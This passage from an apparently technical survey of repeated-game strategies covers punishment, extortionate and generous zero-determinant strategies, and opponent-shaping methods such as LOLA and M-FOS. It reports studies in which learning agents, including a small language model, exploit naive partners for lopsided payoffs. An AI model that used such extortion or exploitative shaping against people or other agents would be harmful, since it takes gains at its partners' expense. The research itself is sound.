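Bully is the better teacher for a simple learner in the assurance game, where it earned 2.85 to Godfather's 1.39. A leader that always cooperates gives the learner the same incentive every round, so the learner needs no memory to respond to it. Godfather does better only in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where no fixed move by the leader will produce cooperation, and only with partners who can link this round's payoff to their last move.

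### What punishing costs the leader

In the prisoner's dilemma, the leader loses nothing by punishing a partner who defects, because defection is also the leader's best response. In chicken, each crash gives the leader half a point less than swerving would. Godfather still requires the leader to drive on, because step 4 depends only on how much the partner loses.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, reduce what the leader loses by punishing. The leader caps what the partner may earn while being punished, then chooses the behaviour that earns the leader the most while keeping a best-responding partner at or below the cap. They call this a Stackelberg punishment, because without the cap it is the Stackelberg commitment from the previous section. An efficient algorithm can compute it for games where the players take turns and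 the game branches like a tree.

One example is a self-driving car programmed to avoid collisions above all else. It will always back down, so human drivers who discover this can push in front of it whenever they like. Threatening to crash into them is hardly acceptable, so the car needs a punishment that is safe and doesn't reduce its own payoff too much.

In Cooper and colleagues' online game, a human-controlled car and a virtual self-driving car approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and the car that starts closer has the right of way. Players earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross. Each played 20 rounds and started closer in half of them.

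The harshest punishment would be to block the bridge indefinitely, but then the self-driving car would never get across either. Crossing first at full speed, regardless of who has the right of way, limits the human to about 10 cents and costs the car nothing. To lower the human's earnings further, the car has to stay on the bridge longer, and every two extra seconds cost both drivers a cent. Cooper and colleagues capped the human's earnings at 2 cents, which meant the car blocked the bridge for 18 seconds before moving on.

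In the simplified game used to compute the policy, going first seems to be worth only about 2 cents more to the human than going second. One round of punishment takes away about 8 cents, so bullying the car should benefit only someone who cares very little about the next round.

The self-driving car used this punishment as in tit-for-tat. It followed the right-of-way rules until the human bullied it, either by forcing it to back off the bridge or by blocking it until time ran out. It then punished the human in the next round. A control group faced a car that always gave way. About 15% of the people in each group never bullied the car, and the two cars behave identically towards such people, so Cooper and colleagues compared only those who bullied at least once.

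| | Always gives way | Punishes bullying |
|---|---|---|
| Bullied once and then stopped | 0 | 14 |
| Bullied more than once | 16 | 17 |

All 16 people in the control group bullied again, while 14 of the 31 who faced the punishing car stopped after a single attempt (p = 0.0016), and most of the others gave up after a few more. One of them wrote that a single try was enough to see that the gains from barging through were lost in the next round. People in the punished group were also more likely to describe their own driving as fair (73%, compared with 32% in the control group). They didn't resent the car much either, as 85% called its driving fair (compared with 91% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance).

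The punishing car also sounded its horn when it was being bullied and throughout each round of punishment, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the horn from the effect of the delay. The samples were small, and the stakes were only a few cents in a simplified road scenario. Still, the basic prediction held up. People exploited a car that always gave way, many knowing that it was unfair, and most of them stopped when the car made a threat it could carry out safely.

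### Which outcome to offer

In each of the three games from the first section, the rule finds only one targetable pair, so the leader has no choice to make. Most games have more, and the number grows quickly if the players can agree to alternate between outcomes. Munoz de Cote and Littman's *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* notes that the folk theorem may allow infinitely many average payoffs. In *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, Crandall (2014) counted only the offers that repeat one pair of moves or alternate between two, and found six in the prisoner's dilemma and between 18 and 187 in a set of random games with five moves per player.

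Two standard rules for choosing among them both start from each player's gain over its security level. The egalitarian point maximizes the smaller gain, and the Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two gains.

Maximizing the product of the players' gains over their security levels can lead to a different outcome than the egalitarian rule, which equalizes those gains. In Shoham and colleagues' game, the security levels are 2 for the leader and 0.67 for the partner. Up and Right gives the leader 3 and the partner 2, while Down and Right gives them 4 and 0. Always playing Up and Right yields gains of 1 and 1.33, which maximizes their product. Under the egalitarian rule, the leader would play Down in one round out of nine, for averages of 3.11 and 1.78, so that each player gains 1.11. A greedier leader could play Down almost two thirds of the time, as in the previous section's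 mixed commitment, which leaves the partner barely above its security level. The Godfather rule allows this if offers can alternate between outcomes.

Computing the threats is relatively easy. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) gives an efficient algorithm that, for any repeated two-player game, finds a pair of equilibrium strategies that can be described with a small number of states. Munoz de Cote and Littman extended the approach to games in which each round consists of many steps, such as two players moving around a grid, with the egalitarian point as the target.

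The harder part for the leader is knowing what the partner wants. Crandall ran tournaments between eight strategies in 50 random games with three moves per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. His version of Godfather offered the outcome with the largest product of gains. With accurate knowledge of its partners' payoffs, Godfather had the highest average payoff over the first 100 rounds, level with a strategy that starts out identically. When he added random errors to that knowledge, with a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.30, the payoffs of Godfather and Bully dropped substantially. Two strategies that kept testing several offers and several ways of following were hardly affected. A leader that makes a single offer based on a wrong guess about its partner's payoffs may punish the partner for refusing something that wasn't worth accepting.

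### Slips and misreadings

A leader can err by punishing too readily as well as by making the wrong offer. Crandall's leaders track how much the partner has gained by departing from the offer, add a small margin, and punish until the total is back to zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, one defection by the partner brings the total to a little over 2 points. If the partner cooperates while the leader punishes it, it earns 0 instead of 3, which clears the total in one round. If it defects again, it earns 1, which is only 2 less than the offer would give, so the margin remains and the leader punishes for another round.

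In assurance, a partner who defects against a cooperating leader earns 2 instead of 3, so it has no gain to repay and the leader keeps cooperating. This avoids the pointless retaliation that lowered Godfather's score by a few hundredths of a point in Littman and Stone's simulations. For larger games, *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall, 2014) goes further and has the leader punish only when a deviation has substantially lowered the leader's own payoff, because leniency can sometimes end cycles of unnecessary punishment.

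Misreading the partner is more serious, because it weakens the threat itself. Suppose that the leader plays tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma but mistakes the partner's move with probability *e*. It will sometimes punish a partner who cooperated and sometimes reward one who defected. Complying now pays only if

γ ≥ (2 − *e*) ÷ 3(1 − 2*e*)

If the leader makes no mistakes, the threshold is 2/3, as before. If the leader is wrong one time in ten, the partner needs a discount factor of at least 0.79. If it is wrong one time in five, the threshold reaches 1, and no partner is patient enough.

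Chicken is much more robust to mistakes. They make the threat less reliable here too, but they also make refusing more dangerous, since the leader may drive on by accident when the partner refuses. The two effects cancel exactly, so the threshold stays at 1/3 as long as the leader is right more than half the time. Mistakes still lower both players' payoffs, because they lead to undeserved punishments.

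### Whether the partner can read the offer

Littman and Stone had in mind the auctions in which the US Federal Communications Commission sells radio licences. Bidders may not discuss who should get what, because that would be illegal collusion, but they can leave a rival's licences alone and raise the price of those licences if the rival doesn't do the same. In Littman and Stone's daily auction, a bidder using Godfather bids on one item. If the other bidder bids on both, the Godfather bidder bids on both the next day. When the two cooperate, the seller gets $1 for each item instead of $3. For this to work, the leader has to communicate the threat and convince the partner that it will carry it out, and the partner must be able to see that it would be better off complying.

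Many learning algorithms fail at that last step, including ones more complex than the memoryless Q-learner. Crandall describes two players who share a limited supply of electricity each day. Player 1 has a late-night task worth 20.2 points, which it can run only if player 2 skips a task worth 5.7 shortly before. Player 2 has an early-morning task worth 22.2, which it can run only if player 1 holds off on one worth 7. The obvious deal is for each to leave room for the other's big task. If player 2 breaks the deal, player 1 can punish it by running the 7-point task early the next morning.

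Crandall tried two standard learning algorithms in this game, each paired with a copy of itself. There were far too many possible histories for them to track, so they ignored what had happened on earlier days. Neither pair found the deal, and both big tasks went undone. Munoz de Cote and Littman's method, which computes the egalitarian outcome and backs it with threats, did much better when paired with itself. But the method never learns, so it was ineffective against a partner that didn't play its part.

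Crandall suggests preventing deviations when a partner can't perceive punishment. His leader anticipates the deviations the partner might make and makes them unprofitable in advance by keeping the difference between the two players' payoffs as small as possible, however much this lowers its own payoff. The partner needs no memory to respond to this, because a deviation is unprofitable when it happens.

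With people, a clear signal may serve some of the same purpose. Cooper and colleagues report anecdotally that without the horn, their participants didn't understand why the self-driving car behaved as it did.

Littman and Stone observe that a partner can sometimes benefit from pretending it can't recognise the effects of its own actions well enough to be worth threatening. In chicken, a leader who believes this has no reason to keep crashing, because the partner won't learn from it. The leader will do better to swerve, and the partner then gets 3.5 a round.

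## The case for claiming a fixed share: extortion and generosity

The Godfather strategy targets one outcome and punishes everything else. A leader can instead fix how the players divide the gains from cooperation and let the partner decide how large those gains are. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player who remembers only the last round can do this alone in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The two players' long-run average payoffs fall on a straight line that the leader has chosen, whatever the partner does.

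An extortionate strategy enforces this line:

leader's average − 1 = χ × (partner's average − 1)

Mutual defection pays 1, so the equation compares the players' gains over mutual defection. The extortion factor χ is the number of points the leader gains for each point the partner gains. This strategy enforces a factor of 3:

| Last round | Leader's probability of cooperating now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 9/13 |
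| Only the leader cooperated | 0 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/13 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Only the partner can end a run of mutual defection. It must cooperate alone, earning 0 points a round, for nearly two rounds on average before the leader joins in. After a round of mutual cooperation, the leader defects with probability 4/13, which is how it gets the larger share. Against a partner who always cooperates, the leader cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages about 3.73 points a round to the partner's 1.91. The leader therefore gains 2.73 over mutual defection, and the partner gains 0.91, a third as much.

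### Why the line holds

Each round has a balance, equal to the leader's gain over mutual defection minus three times the partner's. The balance is −4 when both cooperate (2 − 3 × 2), −13 when only the leader does, 7 when only the partner does and 0 when both defect. The average payoffs lie on the line when the balance averages zero.

Each of the four probabilities in the table is 1 if the leader cooperated in the last round, or 0 if it defected, plus a thirteenth of that round's balance. After mutual cooperation this gives 1 − 4/13, or 9/13. After a round in which only the partner cooperated, it gives 0 + 7/13, or 7/13.

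Each round's expected balance is therefore 13 times the change in the leader's probability of cooperating from that round to the next. Because that probability stays between 0 and 1, its changes can't add up to more than 1 in either direction, so the expected balances can't total more than 13 points either way, however long the game lasts. After 1,000 rounds, their average is within 0.013 points of zero.

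The argument holds for any partner. Press and Dyson proved that a partner can't move the payoffs off the line by remembering more rounds than the leader or by changing its strategy on every move. In their own proof, they express the long-run payoffs using determinants, which are numbers calculated from square tables of other numbers, and the leader's choice makes one of the determinants zero. They therefore call the whole family zero-determinant strategies.

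Tit-for-tat belongs to the family, with a factor of 1. The balances are then 0, −5, 5 and 0, so a leader who adds a fifth of the balance copies the partner's last move. Tit-for-tat forces equal payoffs in the long run.

A leader can also react more gently by adding a twenty-sixth of the balance. This gives probabilities of 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0, which enforce the same factor of 3 more slowly. According to *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the definition of extortion requires an exact algebraic relation between the probabilities, but small errors have a limited effect. If each probability in the table is off by up to one percentage point, the average balance can drift from zero by at most 0.13.

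### How much the leader can claim

The more the leader claims, the less the partner gets for cooperating. These are the averages when the partner always cooperates:

| Extortion factor | Leader | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 |

As the factor grows without limit, the leader's average approaches 4.33 and the partner's approaches 1. In that limit, the partner has no reason to cooperate. Collina and colleagues also give 4.33 as the ceiling for a leader who commits to a whole program. But an extortioner's partner doesn't have to know the program in advance, because the reward for cooperating comes within a few rounds and the partner can discover the deal by trying it.

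Extortion is more limited in other games. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, found that the factor has an upper limit in the snowdrift game, which has the same structure as chicken. With the chicken payoffs from the first section, the limit is 5, and a leader who claims that much ends up driving on in every round. The leader gains 2.5 over a crash and the swerving partner gains 0.5, so Bully is the most extreme form of extortion in chicken. In assurance, extortion lowers the leader's own payoff. A factor of 3 gives the leader 2.5 and a fully cooperative partner 1.5, when both could have had 3.

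### Why a learner gives in

Once the leader has fixed the line, the partner can raise its own payoff only by raising the leader's too. Press and Dyson considered a partner that adjusts its probabilities of cooperating after each of the four outcomes, in small steps, to raise its long-run payoff. If it starts by always defecting, three of these probabilities make no difference at first, because the only outcome is mutual defection. The fourth, its probability of cooperating after mutual defection, affects its payoff with a slope of 15/13 when the factor is 3, so raising it by one percentage point earns the partner about 0.012 more a round. Once the partner sometimes cooperates, the other three probabilities also affect its payoff, and their slopes are positive too.

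Press and Dyson simulated this with a factor of 5, varying how easily the learner could change each setting. In every run, the learner reached the highest payoff on the line, leaving the leader with 3.94 and itself with 1.59, but they didn't prove that it always would. If mutual defection paid more than 2.5, the learner would stay where it started, because the slope there would be negative.

Press and Dyson's learner assumes the leader's strategy is fixed and measures what each change in its own play earns after the leader responds. The one-setting gradient learner and the no-regret learners from earlier sections ignore that response, so they end up defecting against an extortioner, and both players earn 1. Extortion therefore works on a partner that looks a few rounds ahead but assumes the leader's strategy won't change.

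### The generous version

Stewart and Plotkin, whose work Hilbe and colleagues describe, studied a generous counterpart that measures both players' payoffs down from mutual cooperation:

3 − leader's average = χ × (3 − partner's average)

With a factor of 3, the leader falls three points short of the full-cooperation payoff for every point the partner falls short. The method of balances now gives 0, −9, 11 and 4, and adding an eleventh of each gives cooperation probabilities of 1, 2/11, 1 and 4/11. This generous leader always cooperates after mutual cooperation or after exploiting the partner, and sometimes cooperates after the partner defects.

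| Partner's behaviour | Extortion: leader, partner | Generosity: leader, partner |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1, 1 | 0.69, 2.23 |
| Tosses a coin every round | 2.56, 1.52 | 2.06, 2.69 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73, 1.91 | 3, 3 |

Full cooperation is the partner's best reply to both strategies, so the same learner should reach it against either. The leader would then earn 0.73 less a round by being generous than by extorting, and the partner would earn 1.09 more. But generosity is riskier for the leader, because if the partner never learns, the leader earns 0.69 a round, less than the 1 it could guarantee itself by defecting. The partner also has slightly less to gain from learning, since moving from constant defection to constant cooperation raises its payoff by 0.77 a round against a generous leader and by 0.91 against an extortioner.

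### Extorting one partner, or many

Press and Dyson argue for extortion against a partner that simply adapts. The leader picks an extortion factor, starts playing and can then "go to lunch", because the partner's search for a better payoff leads it to cooperate, however clever that search is. An extortioner also never earns less than its partner in the long run.

A partner who realises that the leader could change its strategy can refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' payoffs, in the hope that the leader will settle for less. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. They advise the leader to watch for signs of refusal and, if it finds them, to consider lowering its extortion factor, perhaps to 1. Refusing achieves nothing if the leader really won't change its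 strategy. Experiments can test whether people refuse anyway, and designers can build learners that do.

The case for generosity is strongest in populations where successful strategies spread. Extortioners there also meet each other, and both then earn only 1, because the payoff lines they enforce cross at mutual defection. Suppose everyone in a large population extorts with a factor of 3, except one newcomer who uses the same factor but measures gains from 1.2 instead of 1. Against an extortioner, the newcomer averages 1.05 and its opponent 1.15. The newcomer still does better overall, because the extortioners mostly meet one another and earn 1. In this example, the newcomer comes out ahead only if the population has more than four members.

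Hilbe and colleagues worked out the general case by describing each strategy by its slope, which is 1 divided by the factor, and its baseline, which is what it earns against a copy of itself. An extortioner's baseline is 1 and a generous player's is 3. If new strategies differ only slightly from existing ones, the slope stays the same. If the slope is also positive, so that the two players' payoffs rise and fall together, the baseline in a large population rises until it reaches 3. The population therefore moves from extortion to generosity (which they call compliance). In small populations, sufficiently greedy extortioners can persist.

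Extortioners still help large populations reach cooperation. Always defecting has a negative slope, so a population of defectors doesn't improve by small steps. But an extortioner earns 1 against a defector, the same as defectors earn against one another, so extortion can spread among them by chance. Once it has spread, more cooperative strategies gain an advantage. When Hilbe and colleagues removed extortioners from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size, and large populations almost never reached cooperation. In generous populations, players who always cooperate do as well as everyone else, so they can also spread by chance, and defectors can then exploit them.

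Extortioners could avoid this problem by recognising one another and cooperating. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that this advantage would be short-lived, because opposing strategies would evolve to counteract the recognition. Generous players don't need to recognise one another, since they earn 3 together anyway. Hilbe and colleagues report that a generous strategy outperformed all its rivals, including constant defection, tit-for-tat, Pavlov and an extortioner, in Stewart and Plotkin's round-robin tournaments.

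These results are consistent with Press and Dyson's. In a fixed pair, the partner adapts but never copies the leader, so an extortioner never faces another extortioner. A leader with one learning partner can therefore ignore most of the population argument, but a designer whose program will play against copies of itself has to take it into account.

### How long the game must last

So far the payoffs have been long-run averages. If later rounds count for less, or the game may end after any round, the leader has less opportunity to correct an imbalance. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, calculated the lowest discount factor at which each line is enforceable. For these prisoner's dilemma payoffs and factors above 1, it is

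γ = (2χ + 3) ÷ (4χ + 1)

The threshold is the same for extortion and generosity, at 0.78 for a factor of 2, 0.69 for a factor of 3 and 0.56 for a factor of 10. It falls as the factor rises, so greedier leaders can claim their share in shorter games.

An extortioner must open with a defection, because otherwise a partner who always defected would gain 5 points in the first round and the leader could never recover them. To keep the discounted balance at zero after that, the leader divides each of its four cooperation probabilities by the discount factor γ. With an extortion factor of 3, its probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation is 9/13 before this division. The result must not exceed 1, so γ must be at least 9/13, which corresponds to a game lasting 3.25 rounds on average. At this discount factor, the leader always cooperates after mutual cooperation and cooperates seven times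 in nine after exploiting the partner. A leader with a larger extortion factor cooperates less often after mutual cooperation, so γ can be lower before that probability exceeds 1.

Tit-for-tat's probability cannot be raised because it is already 1. Dimou and McAvoy proved that no strategy can force equal payoffs in this game if there is any discounting. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a partner who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 1.4 and the leader earns 0.9.

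If both players discount at the same rate and the leader adjusts its probabilities in this way, the partner's best reply is still to cooperate in every round. If the leader keeps the original probabilities, full cooperation is the best reply only if the partner is patient enough to have a discount factor of at least 0.77, compared with 2/3 for tit-for-tat. The gentler version of the strategy raises this minimum to 0.89.

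### What else a leader can force

Dimou and McAvoy also give a simple test for whether a leader can enforce a relation between the payoffs. The leader needs one move, or random mix of moves, that keeps the balance at zero or above and another that keeps it at zero or below, whatever the partner does. Defecting and cooperating meet these conditions for a factor of 3, since defecting gives a balance of 7 or 0 and cooperating gives −4 or −13.

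The test works for games with any finite number of moves and for both linear and nonlinear relations, and a computer can check it efficiently. Dimou and McAvoy proved that anything a leader can enforce with a longer memory, it can also enforce using only the partner's last move and the leader's own move probabilities from the last round. Others have extended the theory to several players and to players who take turns. Games whose payoffs change with what the players do are harder. *Autocratic Strategies of Multi-State Games* (Palasciano, 2020) gives examples in which the leader has only one available move for several rounds in a row, so it must remember further back to respond to those rounds when it has a choice again.

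When the players differ, an equal split is no longer the same as a fair one. Dimou and McAvoy consider a game in which each player can pay 1 to help the other. The leader's help is worth 3 to the partner, and the partner's help is worth 2 to the leader, so mutual help leaves the leader with 1 and the partner with 2. A leader can force equal payoffs if the discount factor is at least 3/4, but it can force the 1:2 ratio that mutual help produces only if there is no discounting.

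The same test shows that a leader can fix the partner's payoff but not its own. To fix its own payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, it would need one move that guarantees at least that amount and another that caps it there. But the most it can guarantee is 1, by defecting, and the lowest cap it can set is 3, by cooperating. The partner's payoff is at least 3 when the leader cooperates and at most 1 when it defects, so the leader can fix it anywhere from 1 to 3. For example, cooperating with probabilities 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3 after the four outcomes fixes the partner's average at exactly 2. The leader then averages 0.75 if the partner always defects and 3.67 if it always cooperates.

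A partner facing this strategy has nothing to learn, because everything it tries earns the same. Press and Dyson suggest that the leader could reward whatever behaviour it likes by raising or lowering the partner's payoff according to, say, some feature of the partner's last thousand moves. The leader would have to change the payoff slowly, because it can judge the partner's behaviour only by averaging over many rounds.

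## The case for steering how the partner learns

An extortioner fixes its strategy and waits for the partner to adapt. A leader that is a learning program can do more, because it can account for how each change to its strategy will affect the partner's next adjustment. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the leader hopes to cooperate with the "opponent".

### Looking one update ahead

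Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known method, LOLA. Suppose the leader's strategy has one setting, *x*, and the partner's has one setting, *y*. Their average payoffs are V₁ for the leader and V₂ for the partner. If the partner is a naive gradient learner, each update changes *y* by

Δy = η × ∂V₂/∂y

Here η is the partner's step size, and ∂V₂/∂y is the slope of its payoff as *y* changes. A naive leader would do the same with *x*. A LOLA leader instead tries to maximise the payoff it will have after the partner's next step, V₁(x, y + Δy). If the step is small, this is approximately

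V₁(x, y) + Δy × ∂V₁/∂y

The partner's step depends on *x*, because the leader's behaviour affects the partner's incentives. Taking the slope of this expression with respect to *x* gives the LOLA update, in which δ is the leader's own step size:

change in x = δ × (∂V₁/∂x + η × ∂V₁/∂y × ∂²V₂/∂x∂y)

The first part is the naive update. The second is the opponent-shaping term, which multiplies how much the leader gains if *y* rises by how much raising *x* strengthens the partner's incentive to raise *y*. (Strictly, ∂V₁/∂y also depends on *x*, but Foerster and colleagues ignore this.) When the partner has several settings, the term sums these products over all of them.

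### Why the extra term produces reciprocity

The prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows what the term does. The partner cooperates with probability *q* in every round. The leader cooperates with probability *a* if the partner cooperated in the previous round and *b* if it defected. All three probabilities start at one half.

The partner's slope is then −1.5, so the partner is learning to defect. The leader would gain 3.5 for each unit increase in *q*. The table shows the first update for each of the leader's settings, assuming η = 0.2.

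| Leader's setting | Naive part | Effect on the partner's slope | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, cooperating after cooperation | −0.75 | +3 | 0.2 × 3.5 × 3 = 2.1 | +1.35 |
| *b*, cooperating after defection | −0.75 | −4 | 0.2 × 3.5 × (−4) = −2.8 | −3.55 |

A naive leader would lower both settings equally, so the partner would still have no reason to cooperate. The LOLA leader raises *a* and lowers *b*, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. If *a* reaches 0.7 and *b* falls to 0.2 while *q* is still one half, the partner's slope becomes +0.3 and the partner starts learning to cooperate.

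This result depends on the partner's learning speed η and on the leader's memory. If η is below about 0.07, the shaping term for *a* is too small to outweigh the naive part, and the leader becomes less cooperative even towards a cooperator. A leader without memory has only one probability of cooperating, and raising it makes defection more tempting for the partner. Its shaping term is therefore negative, so it learns to defect faster than a naive learner.

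The formula also has no term for fairness. If the leader has reached tit-for-tat and the partner now always cooperates, the naive part for *a* is −2 and the shaping term is only +0.4, so the leader starts to defect occasionally.

### What LOLA achieved

Foerster and colleagues gave each agent five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. The discount factor was 0.96. Over 50 runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents' behaviour matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the naive learners.

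Those agents calculated their slopes exactly. When they had to estimate slopes from sampled games, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17 and matched tit-for-tat 66% of the time.

In a mixed pair, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, but the LOLA agent gained more, as the slopes in the worked example would suggest.

Foerster and colleagues also used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gains one point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Naive learners collected coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when each LOLA agent had to infer the other's strategy from its moves.

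### Treating the whole learning run as one game

LOLA looks only one update ahead, so it cannot plan to be generous for 20 updates and collect the reward later. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with M-FOS, which treats the partner's entire learning run as one long game, called a meta-game. At each step of the meta-game, the leader chooses a strategy for the next episode of the ordinary game, the players play the episode, and the partner learns from it. The leader's score is its total payoff over all the episodes (100 in the matrix games).

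This turns shaping into an ordinary learning problem. The leader plays many complete learning runs and keeps the choices that lead to high total payoffs, without calculating the derivative of the partner's update. Lu and colleagues trained the leader with standard reinforcement learning and with a genetic algorithm, which varies candidate strategies at random and builds on the best.

With the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as Foerster and colleagues, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and its partner, a naive learner, averaged −2.14. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the partner cooperated often, then alternated between an extortion-like strategy and plain defection. The partner kept changing its behaviour back and forth but never caught up.

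The partner would have earned at least −2 by defecting in every round. Against a partner that always replied perfectly, a leader could have averaged at most −0.5 in this game, and M-FOS almost reached that maximum against a partner that replied badly. Lu and colleagues also tried a stronger partner, which was given the leader's next strategy and took a thousand learning steps towards the best response before playing. M-FOS still averaged −0.71 and settled on a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion without being programmed to use it.

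M-FOS uses one network to play the game and another to direct it from episode to episode. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) replaces both networks with a single one, SHAPER, that has two kinds of memory. Memory within an episode is needed for strategies like tit-for-tat, while memory across episodes lets the leader follow how the partner is learning. SHAPER keeps its memory when the partner updates and clears it only at the end of the learning run.

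In a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER earned 22.44 per episode and its naive partner 21.49, compared with 5.6 to 7.0 for the naive baselines. In the Coin Game, SHAPER earned 4.63 and its partner −3.35. Khan and colleagues consider the Coin Game a poor test because simple strategies can shape a partner in it. A rival method with no memory across episodes earned 5.44 in that game, and its partner earned −4.17.

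### Shaping through estimated values

A third approach keeps LOLA's idea of an extra term but does not simulate the partner's update. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the partner tries to maximise its payoff and chooses a move more often the more it expects to earn from it. A leader can then encourage the partner to repeat a past move by making the rounds after it more rewarding for the partner.

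The formula uses each player's advantage, A₁ for the leader and A₂ for the partner. This is how much better the current round's moves are for that player than its average from the same position, counting later consequences. Standard reinforcement learning makes a move more likely when its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces the leader's advantage in round *t* with

A₁(t) + βγ × [γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …] × A₂(t)

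Here γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. The sum in square brackets is positive if earlier rounds have gone well for the leader. The sign of the extra term depends on that sum and on the partner's current advantage:

| | Move is good for the partner | Move is bad for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rounds went well for the leader | More likely | Less likely |
| Earlier rounds went badly for the leader | Less likely | More likely |

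Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the leader and +3 for the partner, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If the bracket is 2, the adjusted advantage is −1 + 2.7 = 1.7, and the leader learns to cooperate in that situation. If the bracket is −2, the adjusted advantage is −1 − 2.7 = −3.7, and the leader learns not to cooperate.

Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's extra term can be written in a similar form. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, agents trained with Advantage Alignment behaved much like tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, the agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with partners that always cooperate, and partners that always defect could not exploit them.

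They also proved that the extra term is zero when both players are at a Nash equilibrium. This keeps good equilibria stable, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so two agents that have fully settled into it would stay there.

Advantage Alignment takes little enough computation to use on large systems. Piche and colleagues chose it to train language models to cooperate without being easy to exploit. With several players, the formula has one extra term for each partner. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied the multi-player version to a simulation of five companies and three investors facing climate risk. Advantage Alignment agents ended up with the highest total wealth, while spending significantly less on reducing climate risk than ordinary learners. But the researchers had first made such spending 70 times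 as effective, because the original simulation barely posed a dilemma.

The method's results may be hard to reproduce. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tried to reproduce the published results of earlier methods before comparing them. M-FOS passed and SHAPER fell slightly short in the prisoner's dilemma, but they left out Advantage Alignment because it failed.

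### Shaping language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model could shape how another learns. Both agents started from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and chose each move by producing a single token, such as C or D. The naive learner's prompt contained the rules of the game and the last round's moves, and the learner updated after every 20-round episode.

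The shaper's prompt also contained a running count of each outcome. The count carried over between episodes, so it gave the shaper indirect evidence of how its partner was changing. The shaper updated only after five episodes, to raise its total payoff across all of them. After training, each pair played 100 games.

The prisoner's dilemma here pays 4 to a lone defector, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 to a lone cooperator. In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their coins match and loses a point if they don't. The chicken game pays −5 each for a crash, 3 for driving on against a swerver, 1 for swerving alone and 2 each if both swerve. These are the average payoffs per round:

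| | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

Two naive learners averaged 2.00 in chicken, but their payoffs were unequal because every run ended with one player giving way to the other. In the stag hunt, where hunting stag together gives each player 4, 90% of the naive pairs settled on the worse equilibrium, while every shaper led its partner to the better one.

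To check whether the shaper's advantage came simply from its extra information, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode. The count made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies, but in chicken the better-informed player averaged 2.60 and its partner 1.38.

That advantage came from the models' starting habits. At the start of training with the original move labels, the better-informed player drove on and its partner swerved in 40% of rounds. When the partner's labels were changed to N and M, the reverse outcome became common at the start, and the better-informed player lost every time, earning 1.00 to its partner's 3.00. A shaper facing partners with various starting habits, including that one, still averaged between 2.95 and 3.00.

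The experiment shows that extra information alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show what else is needed. Unlike the better-informed learner, the shaper kept its count between episodes and trained for its total over five episodes. The control removed both features at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The shaper also earned at least 3.95 in the prisoner's dilemma against partners that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The study covers only one small model and games with two moves, and the agents could not talk to each other. Larger models that can negotiate might be harder to shape, or better at shaping.

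### Cooperation or exploitation

Researchers have counted two quite different results as success. In one, both players cooperate. In the other, the partner cooperates while the leader takes advantage of it. The partner's payoff tells them apart, as these results from the prisoner's dilemma show:

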